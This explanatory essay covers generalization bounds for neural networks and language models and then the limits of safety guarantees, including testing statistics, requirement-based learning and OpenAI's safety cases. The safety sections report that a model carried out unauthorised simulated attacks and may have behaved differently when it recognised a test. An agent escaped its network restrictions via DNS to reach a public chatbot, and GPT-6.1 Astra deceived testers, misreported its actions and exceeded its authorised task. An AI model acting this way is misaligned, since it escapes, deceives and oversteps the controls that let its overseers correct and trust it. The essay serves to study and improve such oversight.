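| Random guessing | – | 14.97 |

The number in the middle column multiplies the range of the loss, so the largest model has the weakest guarantee even though larger models in this family predict the text better.

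These bounds are much tighter, but they guarantee less. They limit the average loss on newly drawn next tokens that follow text already in the dataset. They do not cover predictions that follow new text. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often so uncertain that a model cannot do well by memorising the one it saw. They also report that an estimate of the bounded quantity has a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. However, they compared GPT-2 models of increasing size, and many measures of quality improve together as models grow.

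The comparison with Markov chains, which predict each token from the previous few by counting, is better evidence. The best Markov chain used one previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. With four previous tokens, the bound rose to 22.4 because the table of counts became so long. GPT-2, with a context of up to 1,024 tokens, had a bound of 7.6. GPT-2's guarantee therefore reflects more than the frequencies of short sequences of tokens.

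*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound for Pythia models with about one weight for every 20 training tokens, the ratio that Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law recommends. If C is the description length in nats per token, the previous bound grew with √(C/2), but the main term in the new one grows with C. At C = 0.001, √(C/2) is about 22 times C. The improvement resembles the one for a classifier with no training errors, because in both cases an average is more reliable when the individual losses vary little around their expected values.

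To illustrate the size of the gap, Finzi and colleagues assume a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and three bits per weight, which makes C about 0.1.

| Source of the gap | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Description length, C × ln V | 1.2 |
| Mixing in random guesses | 0.5 |
| Rounding the weights | 0.1 |
| Variation in the loss | 0.03 |

The total is about 1.8, so with a training loss of about 2, the bound on the true loss is 3.8, compared with about 11 for guessing. The model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14% in training, and the guarantee is about 2%. The real gap is usually tiny when a model sees each document only about once, so nearly all of the 1.8 is slack. The guarantee also applies to the rounded and mixed version of the model, not the original. The team left out the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion weights, because rounding it to four bits did not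 work properly.

### When no bound can be tight

Better proofs can remove only some of this slack. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that in overparameterised settings, no bound that depends only on the training set, the learned function and the class of functions can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution.

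The training set and the learned function may not be enough to estimate error accurately. Suppose a network can represent every yes-or-no labeling of 100,000 images, coin tosses determine the correct labels, and the training set includes 50,000 of them. One algorithm happens to label every image correctly. Another fits the training images but labels the rest arbitrarily, so it gets about half of the rest wrong, or about 25% of all the images. Someone who sees only the training set and the learned function cannot tell these cases apart. An estimate of 12.5% is off by about 12.5 percentage points in both cases, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. An upper bound has to allow for the 25% error in the second case.

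The theorem gives the same value, about 1/8, whenever the number of examples is at most half the VC dimension, and it shows that the failures affect a large share of algorithms and distributions. The description-length bound still holds here but is loose. Writing down 100,000 arbitrary labels takes 100,000 bits, so the bound gives a gap of 0.83 in both cases.

A bound could also take the learning algorithm into account, but Gastpar and colleagues proved a trade-off for such bounds between learning well and estimating how well one has learned. One of their examples uses parity functions, whose output depends on whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd. Any two of these functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. With fewer examples than input bits, several of them fit the data, so an algorithm must favor some over others to have a good chance of picking the right one.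 Its error is zero if the true function is the one it favors and 50% if it is another that fits, and the training data are identical in both cases. In a version with 11 possible outputs instead of two, any estimate of the error is off by at least 0.45 more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss between the two possible errors.

Gastpar and colleagues identify two kinds of assumption that could allow a tight bound. Theorists can specify the data distributions for which the bound should be tight, which would exclude coin-toss labels. Or they can make assumptions about the algorithm that rule out its learning functions that cause the trade-off. Restricting the data seems more promising for images and text, but it requires a usable description of natural data, which nobody has.

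They also acknowledge that others may read their theorems differently. The theorems do not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network, and a user can calculate the bound to check whether it is. That is a good answer for someone who wants a guarantee about one finished network, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know beforehand which networks will generalise.

### Seven requirements for a bound

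Valle-Pérez and Louis drew up seven requirements for a theory that predicts error on new data. The table shows their verdicts on the VC bound and on their own bound. It also shows whether the language-model results above meet the same requirements.

| Requirement | VC bound | Valle-Pérez and Louis's bound | Compression bounds for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted error rises with the complexity of the data | No | Yes | Partly |
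| It falls at the right rate as the training set grows | No | Yes | Not tested directly |
| It reflects differences between architectures | No | Yes, but not width | Partly |
| It reflects differences between optimisers | No | No | Not tested |
| It is non-vacuous and close to the true error | No | Yes | Non-vacuous, but not close |
| It is efficient to compute | Approximately | Promising | Yes |
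| It is rigorous | Yes | Promising | Yes, for the compressed model |

The VC bound fails the second requirement, even though it falls as data are added. For a network with no training errors, the bound falls in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as much data makes it ten times smaller. Real errors often fall much more slowly. If the error is proportional to n^(-0.3), ten times as much data only halves it. One reason for the mismatch is that the VC bound covers the worst data distribution for each n, and the worst distribution can change as n grows.

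Valle-Pérez and Louis tested their bound in over 1,000 experiments, with 19 architectures and five image datasets. The bound tracked differences in error between datasets and between architectures, and it gave good estimates of how fast the error falls with more data. But p does not depend on the optimiser.

The language-model bounds are rated "partly" on data complexity because of an experiment in which Lotfi, Finzi and their co-authors shuffled the tokens in each training sequence. The bounds became weaker, and the one on how often the model's top guess is wrong became vacuous. On architecture, the token-level bounds are stronger for GPT-2 than for Markov chains, but they are also stronger for the smaller LLaMA2 models than for the larger ones, even though the larger ones predict better.

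Valle-Pérez and Louis add that the importance of each requirement depends on the application. A developer comparing architectures may accept an unproved formula that ranks them correctly, but someone who needs a guarantee must have a rigorous bound, even if it is loose.

### How much the bounds explain

Wilson argues that established theory already explains much of what people find mysterious about deep learning. He says the experiments with random labels refute only theories that measure the size of a function class, and the description-length bound handles them correctly. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them almost certainly needs a description about as long. The bound on the gap between training and test error is then about 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network that will get 90% of new images wrong.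 The same architecture trained on correct labels may compress to a much shorter description, which would give a useful bound.

Wilson's general principle is a soft inductive bias, which means allowing every function but preferring simple ones. His example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. It fits a line when the data lie on one, but it can also fit pure noise. He also shows that a Gaussian process, which is not a neural network, can fit noisy labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly and still generalise reasonably well. These examples are convincing evidence that the ability to fit noise is consistent with statistical theory and not peculiar to neural networks. Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he regards its ability to learn representations as relatively distinctive.

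But a bound can be correct without revealing a mechanism. The description-length bound, for example, takes a network's compressed size as an input and does not explain why gradient descent found a compressible network. Simon and colleagues maintain that deep networks optimise and generalise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that many of the quantities in published bounds also rank networks in the wrong order, though this is a weaker objection to Wilson, who relies on compressed size.

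Someone who only wants assurance about a finished network doesn't need a mechanism, and a test set usually gives better assurance than a bound. The 10,000 held-out images at the start of this discussion gave a gap of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 24 points from compressing a network to 1,000 bytes. Gastpar and colleagues argue that a good bound should give an account of when learning works that holds across many conditions, which a test set cannot do. A bound that depends on measuring each network after training provides only part of that account.

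Finzi and colleagues estimated a model's description length from its loss curve. Suppose two computers start with identical networks, and one sends the training text to the other. It encodes each token using its network's current predictions, and both computers then train their networks on that token. The message's length in nats is the sum of the losses during training, and the receiver ends up with the text and the trained network. Sending the text to someone who already had the trained network would take only the final loss times the number of tokens. The difference is an estimate of how much information the network contains. If the loss averages 3.0 nats per token over a billion tokens and ends at 2.5, the network contains about half a billion nats, regardless of its number of weights.

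For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, while the amount of text grew in direct proportion to that number. The description length per token and the guaranteed gap therefore both shrink as models grow. Rounding the weights still gave tighter bounds at Pythia's scale, but Finzi and colleagues expect the loss-curve method to give tighter ones from around 20 to 30 billion weights.

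Someone with a scaling law for the loss could calculate how this guarantee should change for a larger model before training it. But the calculation relies on the measured shape of the loss curve. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument shows the description is short but doesn't explain why, and a full explanation would have to derive the scaling law itself.

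## Guarantees about safety

The bounds just described limit a network's average error on inputs from the same source as its training data. A network can have a low average error and still make a few disastrous mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a car that learns to imitate human drivers. When it meets a rare hazard, it assigns a 50% probability to hitting the hazard and 50% to steering around it. If the human driver steered around it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what the driver did, the loss on this example is ln 2, or about 0.69. With one such hazard in every 10,000 examples, these predictions add only about 0.00007 to the average loss. Slightly better guesses about where people drive in a wide lane would reduce the average loss by more than that.

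After release, a model also meets requests that its developers never sampled, and some users search for ones that make it fail. Finally, the property people want may have no formal definition. Mathematics is an exception, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out, because a sound proof checker can decide whether a proof is valid. Nobody has such a checker for safe advice, so developers have to substitute something they can measure, and any guarantee applies to the substitute.

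### Three million tests for one in a million

If a model fails on a share p of requests, the probability that n independent tests find no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Zero failures in n tests therefore rule out a failure rate above 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million tests without a single failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in a million.

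At ten million requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means ten failures a day. A 95% chance of a day without failures requires a rate of about five in a billion, which would take about 580 million tests to confirm.

The tests also have to resemble actual use. Suppose chemistry questions make up one in 1,000 of the tests but one in ten of the requests after release. Three million tests include only 3,000 chemistry questions, so the failure rate on those could be as high as 0.1%. That would mean one failure in every 10,000 requests overall, a hundred times the rate the tests seemed to rule out. If the tests include no chemistry questions, they put no bound on the failure rate for such questions.

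A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The UK's AI Security Institute ran GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in simulated cybersecurity tasks with the company's standard safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. The institute noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the model. If the model attacked because it knew the attack was simulated, the tests overstate the danger. Tests would understate the danger of a model that behaves well only when observed. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct either error.

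### What an argument about training must establish

A guarantee can apply to a training process or to one finished network. A guarantee about the process means that training produces a network with some property with probability at least 1 − δ. Even if that probability is 99%, the network a company releases could still be one of the failures. A proof that the released network has the property would rule this out, but it would not cover the next training run.

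Each test of a training process requires a whole training run, so developers of large models have to rely on an argument rather than repeated testing. They must describe what the finished network should compute, in enough detail to judge whether that would be safe, and explain why training would produce that computation instead of another with an equally low loss.

The two-weight network is simple enough for a complete argument. It is meant to classify objects by shape, but half of the runs on the original data classify them by colour. A designer could prevent this by adding round blue objects with a correct output of 1. The only weights that then fit every example are 1 for shape and 0 for colour, and gradient descent with a small learning rate reaches them from any starting point. The designer could instead keep the original data and start the shape weight above the colour weight. Training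 never changes the difference between the two weights, so every run classifies a round blue object by its shape. The first argument relies on data that exclude the wrong rule, and the second on a known bias of the training procedure.

Nobody can yet complete either kind of argument for a language model. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI developers to chemical engineers, who adjust their ingredients and use reaction kinetics to predict the product. Scaling laws similarly let developers predict the loss, but not the exact properties of the resulting system.

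### Learning from a sample of requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's Aligned-PAC learning, published in October 2026, describes the intended behaviour through a large collection of requirements, which they call proxies. Each requirement consists of a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of examples and a threshold τ. A network h violates the requirement if its expected loss on D is above τ. The requirements themselves come from a distribution T, and the aim is to minimise

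P₍ℓ,D,τ₎∼T [ Eₓ∼D ℓ(h, x) > τ ]

which is the probability that h violates a requirement drawn at random from T.

For the self-driving car, one requirement could limit the imitation loss in ordinary traffic and another could limit collisions in hazardous situations. Imitating people more closely than the first requirement specifies would then not make up for failing the second. The designer can also make hazards a large share of T, however rare they are on the road.

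The network trains on a limited number of requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure how well its success extends to the rest with the misalignment gap, which is the average squared violation over all of T minus the average over the training requirements. Their main result is that an evaluator can estimate the gap to within ε using a number of fresh requirements and examples that grows as 1/ε². They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

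Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua test most requirements on a few examples each and a small number of requirements on many, and use the second group to correct the estimate. This is more efficient than testing every requirement on the same number of examples. Suppose the loss on each example is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is 0.5. The network exactly meets the requirement, but its average loss over ten examples will often exceed 0.5 by chance, and the squared excess averages 0.0125. Testing more requirements on ten examples each would not remove this error.

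They also describe a simpler pass-or-fail procedure, in which the evaluator draws requirements at random and accepts the network only if its measured loss is within the threshold for every one. Suppose the evaluator wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a network that violates more than 1% of requirements by a margin of over 0.1. The theorem then requires testing 600 requirements on 35 examples each. This is twice the 300 requirements given by the 3/n rule, because 35 examples may reveal a violation only half the time. Lowering the 1% to one in a million would take about six million requirements.

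The margin can make such a certificate much weaker than it seems. If a requirement allows one collision in every 1,000 hazards, a margin of 0.1 means that the procedure may fail to detect a collision rate of 10%. Reducing the margin to 0.001 raises the number of examples to about 347,000 per requirement, or 208 million for all 600 requirements. The evaluator must also freeze the network before drawing the requirements. If a developer changes the network in response to the results, the next evaluation needs new requirements.

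Proxy-boosting, a training method from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, trains a model in each round on a weighted mixture of the requirements. It then measures the model on fresh examples and gives more weight to the requirements the model violates most. The final system picks one of the trained models at random each time someone uses it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that this system meets every training requirement under two assumptions: some network could meet all the requirements by a margin, and each round of training comes close to the best possible result for its mixture. With 100 requirements, a 5% chance of failure and a margin of 0.1 after accounting for training errors, training about 24,400 models, one per round, is enough.

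The second assumption takes for granted much of what a theory of training would have to prove. The theorem also covers only the requirements used in training. The framework links these to other requirements only by treating them all as independent draws from the same fixed T. That is enough for an evaluator to detect whether success has carried over to the other requirements, but not for a developer to predict whether it will. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements would be enough for a realistic network.

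The guarantee also depends on T including the requirements that matter. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI system to write requirements, but warn that this system could produce many near-duplicates or share blind spots with the model being trained.

### Proving something about one network

A trained network is a fixed function, so we can in principle prove facts about it without knowing how training produced it. For example, suppose a network takes 41 votes, each 1 for yes or −1 for no, and outputs their weighted sum, which should be positive exactly when most votes are yes. Checking every combination of votes would take about 2.2 trillion calculations.

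If all the weights lie between 0.98 and 1.02, there is a much shorter proof. With weights of exactly 1, the output would be the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes, which is at least 1 in absolute value because 41 is odd. The deviations from 1 can change the output by at most 41 × 0.02 = 0.82, so they never change its sign. The proof uses only the 41 weights, and it is short because it relies on knowing what the network computes.

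Now suppose that 21 of the weights are 1.03 and the other 20 are 0.97. The deviations could add up to 1.23, so the short proof fails. The network does make mistakes. For example, if yes wins with all 20 lighter votes and one heavier vote, the output is −0.17. But the output depends only on how many heavier and how many lighter votes are yes, so there are 462 cases to check. Checking them all shows that the network is wrong on 8,442 of its 2.2 trillion inputs, or 3.8 in a billion. Random testing would take 260 million tests on average to find one mistake.

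Real networks rarely have such a convenient pattern in their weights. Without one, a worst-case proof has to treat many small deviations as if they all pushed the output in the same direction, and in a deep network these allowances can build up until the bound is useless. One can instead estimate the failure rate by assuming that the deviations behave like independent random numbers. For the voting network, their sum would have a standard deviation of 0.03 × √41, or about 0.19. A mistake requires a majority of one vote and a total deviation of more than 1 in the wrong direction. If the sum follows a bell curve, the probability of both is about 24 in a billion.

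The calculation takes almost no time and correctly shows that failures are extremely rare, which a million tests could not establish. But the answer is about six times too high, and on another network the same assumption could make it too low, so the estimate is evidence rather than a guarantee. Both the estimate and the exact count also apply only if every combination of votes is equally likely. Someone who chose the votes could make the network fail every time.

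A proof about a language model would have to account for every part of the network that could affect the answer. Any description of the network's circuits that leads to a valid bound will do, whether or not it is the one correct interpretation. But the proof would have to use a worst-case bound for any part without a useful description, so explaining most of the network may not be enough.

### What OpenAI asks for before a run continues

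Developers who cannot prove that a model is safe can still assemble evidence that it is. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star", because models show new behaviour at each level of ability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

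The technical guidelines cover three claims. The table is based on The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

| Claim | Evidence or safeguards |
|---|---|
| Training does not encourage misbehaviour | Reviews of the training data, graders that penalise cheating, and limits on how often the model recognises a test |
| The model cannot escape its test environment | Repeated attempts to break out, using checkpoints from the run itself |
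| Monitors will catch misbehaviour | A high detection rate, with alerts that can pause the run automatically |

In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 describes the review process. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by removing parts of the training or by drawing new samples.

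Most of this evidence comes from tests. For example, if a monitor catches all 300 planted attempts at a known kind of misbehaviour, we can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 1% of similar attempts. The nearest thing to a theory of training is the rule that automatic graders should not see a model's written reasoning. The rule rests on the claim that rewarding acceptable reasoning would teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors, but the claim doesn't specify how large this effect would be.

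Some of the evidence also has to carry over from small runs to large ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller ones. No established scaling law covers extrapolating that evidence to the larger run.

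By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depended heavily on isolation and monitoring during training. Several layers of protection are better than one, but their combined failure rate is hard to calculate. Three layers that each miss 1% of dangerous actions would together miss only one in a million if their failures were independent. But if one dangerous action in 1,000 can defeat all three, the combined rate is at least one in 1,000.

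An incident on 20 September shows both the value and the limits of layered safeguards. An agent in a training run that OpenAI had intended to be offline got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI later introduced a central control system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Any task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

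The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that they work by listing risks. An argument that deals with every item on a list can still fail because of something nobody listed, and a T with missing requirements has the same weakness.

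Outside assessors started to examine some of OpenAI's safety claims in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will investigate. One is about the training process, and says that it did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. The others are that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Evidence for these three would support confidence in the models examined, but would not show that the same training recipe would be safe to use again.

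OpenAI has also proposed that every company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed levels of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company would define these levels mainly by perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so Chinchilla's loss of 1.937 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.9. The rules would therefore be based mainly on the quantity that scaling laws predict best. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Such improvements could make a model more dangerous without moving it to the next level.

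### A model that OpenAI did not release

On the day it published its guidelines, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. But it was less likely than its predecessor to stop before finishing a difficult task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

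The tests kept a flawed model from the public, but only after OpenAI had trained it. The company announced its decision before it had found the cause of the regression. Rewarding persistence may also have taught the model to push past limits on its authority. Testing this explanation would require another training run that changed only the reward for persistence. The answer matters for later models because OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi.

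### Proofs about the outside world

A more ambitious guarantee would cover an AI system's effects on the world. It would need a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a formal specification of what must not happen, and a proof that the system's actions never lead to it within that model. For narrow tasks, this can work without a theory of training. For example, if a neural network controls a drug pump, a simple program can block any dose above 5 milligrams an hour. If the program and the pump work correctly, the limit holds whatever the network has learned.

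One objection is that the specification can leave out dangers. The dose limit does not protect a patient who is allergic to the drug, and adding a rule about allergies still leaves out every danger that nobody has thought of. The problem is worse for a general assistant, because its specification would have to define harm for almost any request.

The model of the world can also be wrong. The agent that escaped on 20 September reached the chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A proof that the agent could not open an ordinary web connection might have been valid, but it would not have prevented the escape if the model of the network left out DNS. Engineers can test the model against reality, but the 3/n rule applies to those tests too.

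Defenders of this approach can reply that a specification doesn't have to describe all harm if it allows only what has been shown to be safe. OpenAI moved in this direction when it cut its training systems off from the live internet. Such restrictions make a system less useful, and the loss grows with the variety of tasks people want it to do. An assistant that gives medical or legal advice affects the world through what people do with its answers, and no existing model predicts that well enough to support a proof.
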